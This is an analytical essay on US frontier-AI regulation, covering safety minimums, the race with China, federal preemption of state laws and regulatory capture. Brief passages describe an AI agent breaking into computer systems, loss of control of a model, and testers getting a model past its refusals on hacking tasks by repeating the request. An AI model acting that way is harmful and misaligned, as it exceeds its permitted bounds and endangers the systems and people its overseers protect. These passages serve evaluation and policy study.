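- Each extra unit of safety costs more than the last, following the squared terms above.
- The specialist can add safety but cannot remove it.
- Both companies know the rules and each other's costs, and each maximises its own profit.
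- The regulator can measure safety and always enforces the minimum.
- If either company drops out, both earn nothing.

The safety minimum for the specialist can backfire only if it is "weak", meaning below the safety level the companies would have reached anyway.

The assumption that customers pay for safety is hardest to accept for catastrophic risks. A company buying an AI coding assistant has little reason to pay extra to stop a stranger from using the same AI to build a weapon. If customers pay nothing for that kind of safety, a minimum standard may still protect the public, but for the companies it is only a cost. The model also leaves out rival developers outside the regulator's reach. It treats development as a single round, so it cannot show whether a rule would delay anything.

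The model is more useful as a warning about where to place duties. A law that regulated hospitals and banks using AI but asked nothing of the companies training the models would come closest to the second row. The EU's AI Act places duties on both groups. SB 53 covers only the developers, so it avoids that problem. In a larger example with three specialists, Laufer and colleagues found that regulating the developer alone raised safety slightly and regulating everyone did better. But because SB 53 holds companies only to standards they write themselves, it is cheaper to comply with than the minimums in the model and does not guarantee any particular level of safety.

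## The argument that rules would let China overtake

Every company in the model by Laufer and colleagues answers to the same regulator. In the real industry, an American law has little hold over a company that trains its models in China and sells them only there. Many opponents of AI bills conclude that safety rules would slow the United States alone and let China take the lead. Their argument has four premises:

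- The United States is ahead of China in AI, and being ahead matters.
- Safety rules shorten the lead.
- China will not restrain its own developers.
- Losing the lead would be worse than the risks the rules reduce.

Vice President JD Vance made a well-known version of this argument at the AI summit in Paris in February 2025. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said, and he warned other governments against technology from authoritarian regimes. President Trump said more bluntly in September 2026, after his Washington summit with the Chinese leader Xi Jinping, that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

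The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that the greatest risk of AI is that China will dominate it instead of the West. Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, told the *Financial Times* in November 2025 that China was going to win the race, and complained about the number of AI rules that American states might pass. He softened the prediction soon afterwards. Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies and Nvidia sells them chips, so both men have money at stake if development slows. That is a good reason to check their premises, though it doesn't make them wrong.

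### How far behind China is

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a capability index. On this index, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. In May 2026, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, estimated that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the leading American models.

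Other estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the parameters private. The strongest open-weight models are now mostly Chinese, so these estimates also give a rough idea of the national gap. For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and found the last date when the frontier was not clearly better than that model. The average lag was four months, or six if the open model had to score strictly higher than the closed one.

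Britain's AI Security Institute tested only hacking ability. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that on 70 short tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it matched a model released almost seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the newer GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on cyber in October.

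| Estimate | Comparison | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Chinese and US models, general ability | 7 on average, range 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 and leading US models, general ability | About 8 |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, general ability | 4, or 6 on the stricter test |
| AISI, July 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, cyber | 4 to 7 |
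| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, cyber | 6 to 7 |

The real gap may be larger. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones. It also notes that American companies sometimes hold back their best models. It is unclear whether the gap is closing. AISI's cyber estimate fell from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months in 2026, while Epoch's general estimate for open-weight models rose from three months to four.

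China's main handicap is a lack of computing power. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

Whether a lead of about seven months matters depends on how it is used. AISI values the gap between closed and open models because it gives defenders time to fix weaknesses before anyone can download a model capable of exploiting them. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that in November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent similarly called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers already use.

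People who expect the lead in AI to decide which country dominates the century usually make a stronger assumption, that AI will soon speed up its own development and turn a head start of a few months into one of years. That may be right, but faster development would also leave people less time to notice and correct a dangerous model. Anyone who uses this assumption to argue that winning matters more should also raise their estimate of the danger of an accident.

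### How much of the lead a rule would use up

Safety rules differ enormously in their effects on timing, a difference the second premise leaves out. The table compares some assumed delays with the average Chinese lag and the smallest lag Epoch has measured, assuming that only American companies wait and Chinese companies keep the same pace.

| Rule | Assumed delay | Share of a 7-month lead | Share of a 4-month lead |
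|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency report at release | Up to 1 week | Up to 3% | Up to 6% |
| Outside testing before release | 1 month | 14% | 25% |
| Six-month pause | 6 months | 86% | 150% |
| One-year pause | 12 months | 171% | 300% |

Requiring AI developers to publish reports, as California's SB 53 does, barely affects the US lead over China. A one-year pause by the United States alone would erase the average lead and put China five months ahead. The race argument is therefore weak against most of the laws that states have passed, but much stronger against a unilateral pause.

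The effect also depends on whether a rule delays releases or research. If a company trains its next model while outsiders test the current one, a month of testing delays every release by a month, but the delays don't accumulate. A rule that slowed research by 10% would set the company back 1.2 months every year and erase a seven-month lead in about six years.

The assumption that China would keep its pace if American developers slowed down may be too pessimistic. Chinese developers can train their models on the answers of American ones, a method called distillation. If they rely on it heavily, slower American progress would slow them too. In a joint test by AISI and CAISI, the Chinese model Kimi K3 fell well short of the leading American models at exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser, and The Decoder suggests distillation as a possible explanation. Nobody has measured how much Chinese progress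 depends on distillation.

### Whether China restrains its own developers

China already regulates AI, in some ways more tightly than the United States. Since August 2023, companies have had to complete a security assessment and a state registration before offering the Chinese public a chatbot or similar service that could influence public opinion. A 2024 technical standard lists 31 risks to test for and requires at least 90% of sampled answers to be acceptable. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content.

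Chinese companies have stayed within months of the frontier under these rules, so a check before release does not by itself ruin a country's AI industry, although the companies might be closer to the frontier without it.

However, much of this regulation protects the government from unwelcome speech. The 2023 rules exempt research and products that a company doesn't offer to the public in China. An official safety framework, updated in September 2025, discusses weapons and loss of control, but it is not binding. The models' behavior gives some support to the third premise. Kimi K3 helped testers develop exploits without refusing, and when DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, AISI repeated the request until it complied. China clearly restrains its developers, but there is little evidence that it restrains them over catastrophic risks.

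### The race as a game

Even a government that would prefer a slower race may refuse to slow down first. Suppose the United States and China each choose whether to restrain their developers or let them race. A country that races alone gains 10 and the other loses 10. If both race, neither gains an advantage and each loses 2 in extra spending. Each cell below lists the American payoff first, and the numbers are illustrative.

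| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US restrains | 0, 0 | −10, 10 |
| US races | 10, −10 | −2, −2 |

The United States does better by racing whether China restrains itself (10 rather than 0) or races (−2 rather than −10). The same holds for China, so both race and get −2, although both would prefer the 0 from mutual restraint. The race argument usually assumes this situation, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma.

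Now suppose that racing can cause an accident in which each country loses 100, whoever caused it. The chance of an accident is 15% if one country races and 20% if both do. Each country then expects to lose another 15 in the first case and 20 in the second.

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US restrains | 0, 0 | −25, −5 |
| US races | −5, −25 | −22, −22 |

If China races, the United States still does better to race too, because −22 is more than −25. But if China restrains itself, the United States now does better to do the same, since racing alone would bring −5. Mutual restraint is now stable, because neither country gains by breaking it. Mutual racing is also stable, so each country's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. With these payoffs, restraint has the higher expected payoff if a country thinks the chance that its rival will restrain itself is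 above 37.5%.

The fourth premise matters here. Suppose a country that fell behind alone lost 50 instead of 10, because it could never catch up. Restraint would then make sense only if the country were about 90% confident that its rival would also hold back. If instead the accident risk were only 5% when one country races and 10% when both do, racing alone would yield 5. Racing against a racer would yield −12, better than the −15 from restraint, so the first table's dilemma would return. Two people can therefore agree about China's intentions and still disagree about racing, because one fears defeat more and the other fears accidents more.

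Verification, meaning inspections or technical checks that reveal whether the other side is keeping its word, helps in two ways. In the second game it can give each country the confidence it needs. In the first it can make cheating unprofitable. If inspectors catch a cheat early with probability *d*, and the other side then races too, cheating is worth

10(1 − *d*) − 2*d* = 10 − 12*d*

This falls below zero once *d* is above about 83%. "Early" has to mean before the cheat has built a decisive lead, which is hard to achieve when the countries are only months apart. Large training runs need many specialised chips and a lot of electricity, which inspectors can look for. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposed treaty would therefore have countries keep large clusters of AI chips in monitored facilities. Inspectors would find it much harder to check research into more efficient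 training methods.

The tables also treat restraint as all or nothing. A country seven months ahead can spend one month on testing without ending up in the cell where it loses 10, so the tables describe a long pause much better than a law that requires incident reporting.

### Other ways to protect the lead

Some people see the same rivalry with China but conclude that the United States should control chip exports. Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued in January 2025 that well-enforced export controls would be the most important factor in whether China could match the United States. A longer lead would also give American companies more time for safety work. Wiblin thinks Congress probably has bipartisan majorities for stronger controls and for action against chip smuggling, and that both measures would strengthen the United States' bargaining position if it ever wanted a treaty with China.

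On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened the controls, including on overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power. Bessent said that Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy with a licence, and that Chinese companies were ordering few of them as they tried to build their own supply. He thought China was probably many years behind in chips. The low orders are also consistent with critics' frequent warning that controls push China to become self-sufficient. Huang has called the controls a failure. His version of the race argument is unusual because he wants America to win partly by selling China more of the chips it lacks. His view makes sense if winning means that the world builds on American chips, but much less sense if it means having the best model.

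Retaliation is another drawback. According to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, and its suspension of a ban on exporting certain critical minerals to the United States was due to expire later that month.

A country can also lose its lead through theft. A rival that copies a model's trained parameters gets the finished model without paying for the research or the training, and saving developers a week of paperwork does not prevent that. Wiblin considers it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already doing this, and wants Congress to make companies fix their security before they train more powerful models. The public evidence doesn't settle whether it is, because Chinese companies' released models still trail by months, but a government that had stolen a better model might well keep it secret.

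Some safety rules could extend the US lead over China. SB 53 already makes large developers explain how they protect their models' parameters, though it sets no minimum security standard. A strict security rule would slow companies down, but many people would probably support it because they worry about China.

### The US-China dialogue

The two governments have started to talk about shared risks. On 25 September 2026 the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China and a channel for warning each other about incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical, but the Chinese one calls the talks an AI dialogue. China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

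Bessent set out the aims of the talks on 10 November. He expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

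Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, but that this would not change the competition for AI supremacy. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a report by the Chinese state agency Xinhua that Xi told Trump the countries should work together to keep AI under human control. These are statements of intent, and neither government has announced inspections or a limit on how fast its companies develop AI. The talks are therefore still far from the verified restraint that the payoff tables require.

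In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations suggests that the modest September results may be close to the most that US-China relations allow. He says China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up. He still thinks talks could help both governments understand the risks. That understanding matters in the second payoff table, where restraint is stable only if both countries believe the accident risk is real.

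Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one government alerts the other. He thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country. The United States has no federal law requiring such reports, and SB 53 may not cover a break-in that injures nobody. For now, American alerts to China could therefore depend on what companies choose to tell Washington.

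## The argument that one national rule should replace state laws

The leading House bill on frontier AI would require such reports, but it would also stop states from imposing similar duties. Lawyers call it preemption when federal law displaces state law, and Congress, the White House and the states have been fighting over it since mid-2025.

Companies offer the same model in every state, so if each state writes its own rules, a developer has to follow all of them. Supporters of preemption argue that the additional sets of rules add cost without adding much safety, and that Congress should therefore write one rule to replace the state laws.

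### The complaint about a patchwork

Critics of the "patchwork" of state laws often begin with conflicting definitions. At a Washington panel on 1 December 2026, Matt Schruers, head of the technology trade group Computer & Communications Industry Association, warned that states could define AI products differently, which would leave developers unsure what the law requires. He also pointed to online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they could use to do it (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

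Supporters of a single national rule also complain about duplicate filings. A developer that loses control of a model may have to report the same event to several state agencies, each with its own form and deadline.

Critics also object that one large state can set the rules for everyone. A voter in Utah may have to live under rules written by California legislators she cannot vote out. In a December 2025 executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), Trump complained that state laws sometimes "impermissibly regulate beyond State borders". This objection partly undercuts the other two. If every developer follows California's rule everywhere, little of the patchwork remains, and the dispute is about who should set the rule.

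CCIA's chief economist estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, of which about $561 billion is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure rests on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. The same analysis counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. These bills cover AI in general, so neither the count nor the $600 billion estimate is much help in judging the cost of a few laws on catastrophic risk.

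### How much the frontier laws differ

California, New York and Illinois share their thresholds, so the heavier duties apply to a developer in all three states or in none. The table shows what a developer would have to do to comply with all three laws once they are fully in force. It draws partly on *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank on data and privacy law.

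| Duty | States | Work for a company covered by all three |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | All three | One document, with small additions at most |
| Transparency report | All three | One report per release |
| Incident reports | All three | Meet the shortest deadline and notify each state |
| Ownership and business filings | New York, Illinois | Two filings to keep current |
| Outside audit | Illinois | One audit a year |
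| Notice of whistleblower rights and an anonymous channel | California, Illinois | One internal system |

The three laws overlap somewhat, mainly in the filings they require, but they don't obviously contradict each other. A company can obey all three by following the strictest version of each duty. If the duplicate work cost $1 million a year, which is probably an overestimate, that would be 0.2% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold.

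The states have also prepared for a federal law. All three let a developer meet its incident-reporting duty by following a federal standard that the state recognises as equivalent or stricter. Illinois also allows this for safety frameworks and audits. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* explains that the developer files a declaration choosing the federal standard, and that breaking that standard then counts as breaking state law. Congress could remove much of the duplication without preempting state laws, if state officials recognise its standard.

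The patchwork complaint is weak against these three laws as they stand, but more persuasive as a prediction about future state laws. California's November recommendations on shutdown orders and outside testing have no counterpart in New York or Illinois. Democrats won full control of six more state governments in the November elections, and many candidates had promised to act on data centres and digital surveillance (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a technology policy group, argued in May that preemption gets harder the longer Congress waits, because the laws differ (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands*, 2026).

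### Full, conflict and floor preemption

A federal law can displace state laws to very different degrees. Utah's HB 286 is a good example. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who used to work in sales at Google, proposed the bill in 2026. It would have required the largest developers to publish a safety plan and report incidents within 15 days. Those with popular chatbots that children could foreseeably reach would also have had to publish a child protection plan. The bill would have given whistleblowers a right to sue.

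Suppose Utah had passed the bill, and Congress then passed a law requiring an independently audited safety plan and incident reports within 72 hours, with nothing about children or whistleblowers. Congress could choose among three kinds of preemption:

- Full preemption reserves a whole subject for the federal government, here the duties of AI developers. States may not add to the federal rule, even to make it stricter.
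- Conflict preemption displaces a state rule only if a company cannot obey both laws, or if the state rule obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. Courts apply it even when Congress has written no preemption clause.
- Floor preemption sets a federal minimum that displaces weaker state rules and leaves stronger ones standing.

| Utah's rule | Full | Conflict | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan without an audit | Falls | Stands | Falls |
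| Incident reports within 15 days | Falls | Stands | Falls |
| Incident reports within 24 hours, if Utah tightened its deadline | Falls | Stands | Stands |
| Child protection plan | Falls | Stands | Stands |
| Whistleblowers' right to sue | Falls | Stands | Stands |

The state laws all survive conflict preemption because a company that reports to the federal government within 72 hours can easily also report to Utah within 15 days. State and federal law would conflict if, for example, Utah ordered companies to publish test results that Congress had ordered them to keep secret.

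A federal minimum standard overrides weaker state laws but lets states add different, stricter requirements, so it only partly resolves the complaint about a patchwork of state laws. Full preemption resolves it completely, but protection then stays at whatever level Congress chose until Congress acts again.

### Replacing state rules or just removing them

Some people who call for "one national standard" want a federal safety rule to replace the state ones, while others want the state rules gone and would accept little or nothing in their place. In the earlier inequality, a good replacement lowers the cost *C* and leaves the probability of catastrophe *q* about the same. Removing the state rules brings *C* close to zero but returns *q* to *p*, the probability without any rule.

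The arguments about duplicated filings and conflicting definitions support only replacing state laws with a national rule. Anyone who wants to remove the state laws without replacing them also needs to show that they do too little good to be worth keeping. A simple way to tell the two positions apart is to ask what obligations to the public a large developer would have the day after the state laws ended.

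### The moratorium and the executive order

In 2025 Republicans made the first big attempt to block state AI laws by putting a ten-year moratorium on them into a budget bill. The Future of Privacy Forum describes it as a broad bar on enforcing laws that "limit", "restrict" or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. Supporters tried a five-year compromise, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

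In November 2025 Trump and House Republican leaders tried to attach a ban on state AI regulation to the annual defence bill, but that attempt also failed. A bipartisan group of 36 state attorneys general wrote to Congress to oppose a ban, according to McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026). The consumer group Public Citizen objected that the ban would strip states of authority "without putting any federal guardrails in place" (Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025)).

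Trump then acted alone. On 11 December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, which had three main tools:

- a Justice Department task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court
- a Commerce Department list of "onerous" state laws
- a bar on some federal broadband money for states with laws on that list

Farmer (2026), in *Executive Order On AI Policy Sets Up Likely Litigations Over State*, a law firm's analysis, says the task force could use the dormant Commerce Clause as one legal theory. This constitutional doctrine limits how far states can burden interstate trade. She also points out that states can keep enforcing a law until a court blocks it. An executive order cannot overturn state law by itself.

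It can still put pressure on legislators. In February 2026 the White House wrote to a Republican leader in Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to Fiefia's bill and considered it "unfixable". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) recounts that the bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, then died in the Senate. Fiefia unseated a state senator in June with 69.5% of the primary vote. The deterrent worked less well elsewhere. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that states were increasingly regulating AI six months after the order.

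On 20 March 2026 the White House sent Congress a legislative framework proposing that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development" or penalise developers when somebody else uses their product unlawfully. States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children's safety, their say over where data centres go, and control over the AI they buy. The Los Angeles Times article *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI* (2026) lists the framework's main concerns as children, electricity costs, intellectual property, censorship and education. Catastrophic risk is not among them, so for frontier safety the framework looks much closer to removing state rules than to replacing them.

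### Colorado's AI Act and the FTC

The administration's main target in the courts was Colorado's AI Act of 2024, a law about everyday harms that banned "algorithmic discrimination". Trump claimed in his order that the law might force models to produce false results to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both brought suits against it.

Colorado changed the law before any court ruled on the suits. On 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the new version removes "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The suits may have encouraged the rewrite, but legislators also faced a deadline because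 the original act was about to take effect in June.

On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. Under the proposed statement, federal law already "impliedly" preempts a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. Colorado had replaced its act seven weeks earlier, but other states could pass laws like the original.

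EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. Conflict preemption also requires a federal rule that conflicts with the state law, and since Congress has never passed a general AI law, that rule has to come from an older statute. State requirements for safety plans and incident reports would be particularly hard to preempt this way, because they don't regulate what a model outputs.

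### The FRONTIER Act

In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed the first serious replacement for state laws. Their 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act, would have blocked state laws on model development for three years. A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, signed a letter opposing the freeze.

After seven weeks of feedback, the two sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July. Large developers would have to publish safety frameworks that meet federal minimum requirements, report incidents and undergo a yearly audit. Those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would also need a licensed outside organisation to continually assess whether they control catastrophic risk adequately. The Secretary of Commerce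 could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

| Proposal | State laws that would fall | Duration | Federal safety duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Most laws restricting AI | 10 years, later 5 | None |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws specifically on model development | 3 years | Safety plans, incident reports, audits every six months |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Developers' duties on catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports | No limit in the clause | Safety plans, incident reports, yearly audits, emergency orders |
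| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Only laws weaker than the federal one | Text not yet public | The July duties, with wider incident reporting and new rules on recursive self-improvement |

The July bill would be stricter than state laws in some ways. It counts any loss of control of a frontier model as a reportable incident, while California counts one only if it causes death or bodily injury. The bill also covers companies that spend heavily before they earn much. A lab with $100 million in revenue that spent $2 billion on AI development over three years would be "large" under the federal bill but not under the state laws.

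It is unclear which state laws the preemption clause in *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, would override. Section 9 forbids states to "adopt or enforce" any law imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in the three listed areas. If "new" means later than the federal act, the laws of California, New York and Illinois would remain in force, but if it means additional to the federal duties, the parts of those laws that go further would be overridden. Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* describes the bill as overriding "new state laws", but the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the three existing laws as the clause's targets. If Congress passed this wording, courts would probably have to decide what "new" means.

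Under the bill, the Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the minimum requirements for safety frameworks. AVERI, a research institute on AI auditing, called the bill the strongest federal proposal so far but wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements are ready, according to Capitol Releases.

On 19 November, after Democrats had won both houses of Congress, Trahan released an outline that changes the clause to floor preemption. Obernolte has not signed on to the changes, and Lau and colleagues cite a *Politico* report that Trahan may go ahead without him.

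Under a federal floor, someone has to decide which of two laws is more protective, which can be difficult even for specialists. The June draft set a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* called this a vast expansion of liability, because it read the state laws as capping the total at $1 million to $3 million. The Future of Privacy Forum thought the federal penalties might be less strict, because the state laws do not clearly limit a continuing violation to one penalty a day. For a single violation lasting 30 days, the federal maximum would be $30 million, compared with $1 million in California on IAPP's reading. If a state law were stricter on deadlines but weaker on penalties, a court might have to compare the laws duty by duty, and companies could again face a mix of state and federal rules.

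### Fiefia, Butler and Schruers on 1 December

Schruers shared the December panel with Fiefia and with Alan Butler, who heads EPIC. All of them agreed that AI needs more oversight.

Fiefia called the states "laboratories of democracy" that can try different approaches and give Congress examples to copy. This works less well for frontier AI than for something like school policy, because developers release the same model everywhere. A strict rule in one state therefore affects the others too, and nobody can compare a regulated model with an unregulated one. States can still learn which procedures work. Illinois, for example, will find out whether there are enough competent auditors before Congress or Utah has to rely on them.

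He also criticised the June draft's three-year preemption provision, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI." The clause in the July bill covers less but has no end date, so his worry that states would be unable to respond to new risks applies to it for longer. Yet he would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, and children's safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states, which is roughly how the FRONTIER Act divides the work. His disagreement with the Act is therefore smaller than it sounds, and mostly concerns what states may do if the federal rule is weak or out of date.

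Butler wanted Congress to find the strongest state protections and match them. Courts could then settle direct contradictions through ordinary conflict preemption. States would have little reason to go further, and the industry would get most of the uniformity it wants. But matching the strongest law on every point would produce a federal rule stricter than any single state's, which would make it harder to pass.

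Schruers said that "preemption for its own sake is not really an objective" and that the question is whether the country has a harmonised approach. This commits him, at least in principle, to supporting a federal replacement for state laws. He worried most about smaller businesses, which might withdraw from states where compliance is too difficult. But the frontier laws put few duties on small businesses, and the FRONTIER Act would not solve his best example, age verification, because Section 9 leaves states free to make their own rules on it. The bill would unify the laws that already resemble each other most and leave much of the less consistent law on chatbots, hiring and privacy to the states.

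Neither Fiefia nor Butler expected a comprehensive federal law within a year. H.R. 9925 is still in committee and will lapse when the current Congress ends in January, so Trahan would have to reintroduce it. Democrats will have 56 senators and need at least four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require, and Trump could still veto the bill. Obernolte's support would make those votes easier to win, which gives him some influence over how much authority the final bill leaves to the states.

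## The argument that large AI companies will capture the regulator

AI companies will try to shape the rules for frontier AI, whether Congress or the states write them. Some critics expect this influence to lead to regulatory capture, in which the rules protect the companies instead of the public. One version of this argument says the leading companies want strict rules because these keep smaller rivals out, while a contradictory version says they want weak rules that look strict.

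### What counts as capture

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of regulatory capture in 1971. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) quotes his conclusion that "regulation is acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit". One of Stigler's examples was the American airline regulator, which had not allowed a new major carrier since it was created in 1938. The established airlines had to accept controls on their fares and routes but faced no new major competitors.

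Later economists widened the idea. Ernesto Dal Bó's review *Regulatory Capture* (2006) distinguishes a narrow sense, in which a regulated monopoly manipulates the agency meant to control it, from a broad sense that covers any way special interests influence the state. The broad sense includes almost all successful lobbying, so it isn't very useful as an accusation.

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines regulatory capture more precisely, as industry influence bringing about a policy outcome that goes against the public interest. Its examples of such outcomes include high barriers to entry, but also rules that are too weak, lenient enforcement for particular companies, and poor federal laws that preempt state ones.

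| | The outcome serves the public | The outcome harms the public |
|---|---|---|
| Industry influence produced it | Useful lobbying | Capture |
| It would have happened anyway | Ordinary good policy | Ordinary policy failure |

A company that persuades legislators to drop an unworkable reporting form has influenced the law without capturing anyone. An official who agrees with a company after studying the evidence agrees sincerely, as long as the company didn't control which evidence the official saw. A rule can also help incumbents without being the result of capture. Google could meet a strict security standard for model parameters more easily than a new lab could, but the standard may still be worth having if it prevents theft.

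Both conditions are hard to prove. Nobody can observe what a legislature would have done without the lobbying, and people disagree about what the public interest is. When Wei and colleagues asked experts what goals AI regulation should achieve, the experts named 14, and only preventing harm came up in most of the interviews.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle explained why rules that enrich someone often also have sincere supporters. Baptists in the American South supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained from the same bans because legal shops closed for the day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass the bans and the bootleggers quietly gave politicians money, without the two groups having to meet.

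This suggests that a law's details deserve suspicion, though it doesn't show that the Baptists were wrong about alcohol. Sincere supporters often care most about whether a law passes, while those who profit from it care about the details. A bootlegger, for example, would choose a ban on Sunday sales with little effort to catch illegal sellers.

Marc Andreessen applied the idea to AI in *Why AI Will Save the World*. His Baptists are people who sincerely believe that AI threatens humanity. His bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation created a cartel of approved AI companies, protected from start-ups and open-source competitors. But Andreessen invests in start-ups, and Wei and colleagues cite him among the business figures whose accusations of capture seem to serve their own interests.

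The analogy also fits AI imperfectly, because one company can be both Baptist and bootlegger. Anthropic's leaders say that advanced AI could be catastrophic, but they also run a business that would earn more if its competitors faced obstacles. They may not know which motive decides a close question. The legal provisions a company asks for are therefore better evidence than its leaders' stated beliefs.

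### Why AI safety rules are exposed to capture

Several features of frontier AI make capture easier than in many other industries:

- The companies hold most of the knowledge. A regulator usually learns how a model behaved in internal tests only if the developer tells it.
- The gains are concentrated and the costs are spread out. Dickinson applies this old point about interest groups to technology law. One clause can be worth hundreds of millions of dollars to a company and almost nothing to each voter, so the company follows the drafting and the voters don't.
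- Failures may take a long time to show. If a catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year, there is an 82% chance that ten years will pass without one, and a useless rule would look successful the whole time.
- Outside experts depend on the companies. Evaluators need access to the models, and many of them hope to be invited back.

Dickinson treats capture as a reason to avoid technology-specific laws. This doesn't necessarily follow, because an industry can also use its influence to avoid regulation altogether. Under Wei and colleagues' definition, that would also be capture if the public ended up worse off.

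### What 17 interviews found

Wei and colleagues conducted 17 anonymous interviews with experts in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. The experts came from government, universities, think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, mostly in the United States. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. They showed the experts a table of possible channels of influence and asked which ones mattered most in AI policy.

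| Channel | Interviews that identified it | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies steer attention towards some problems and solutions and away from others |
| Advocacy | 13 | Companies and trade associations put their case directly to policymakers |
| Academic capture | 10 | Companies influence what researchers study, or promote particular researchers |
| Information management | 9 | Companies choose what to disclose and what to withhold |
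| Status | 7 | Policymakers defer to people they look up to |
| Media capture | 7 | Companies influence journalists and what they publish |

Most of the experts worried that capture would produce weak rules or none at all, the opposite of Stigler's airline case. One feared that companies would get lawmakers to move duties from the developers of general-purpose models to the businesses that deploy them. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, a weak rule of that kind can make the final product less safe than no rule.

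Most of the experts did not think that industry had already captured American AI policy. Wei and colleagues warn that accusations of capture can be premature while lawmakers are still debating the rules.

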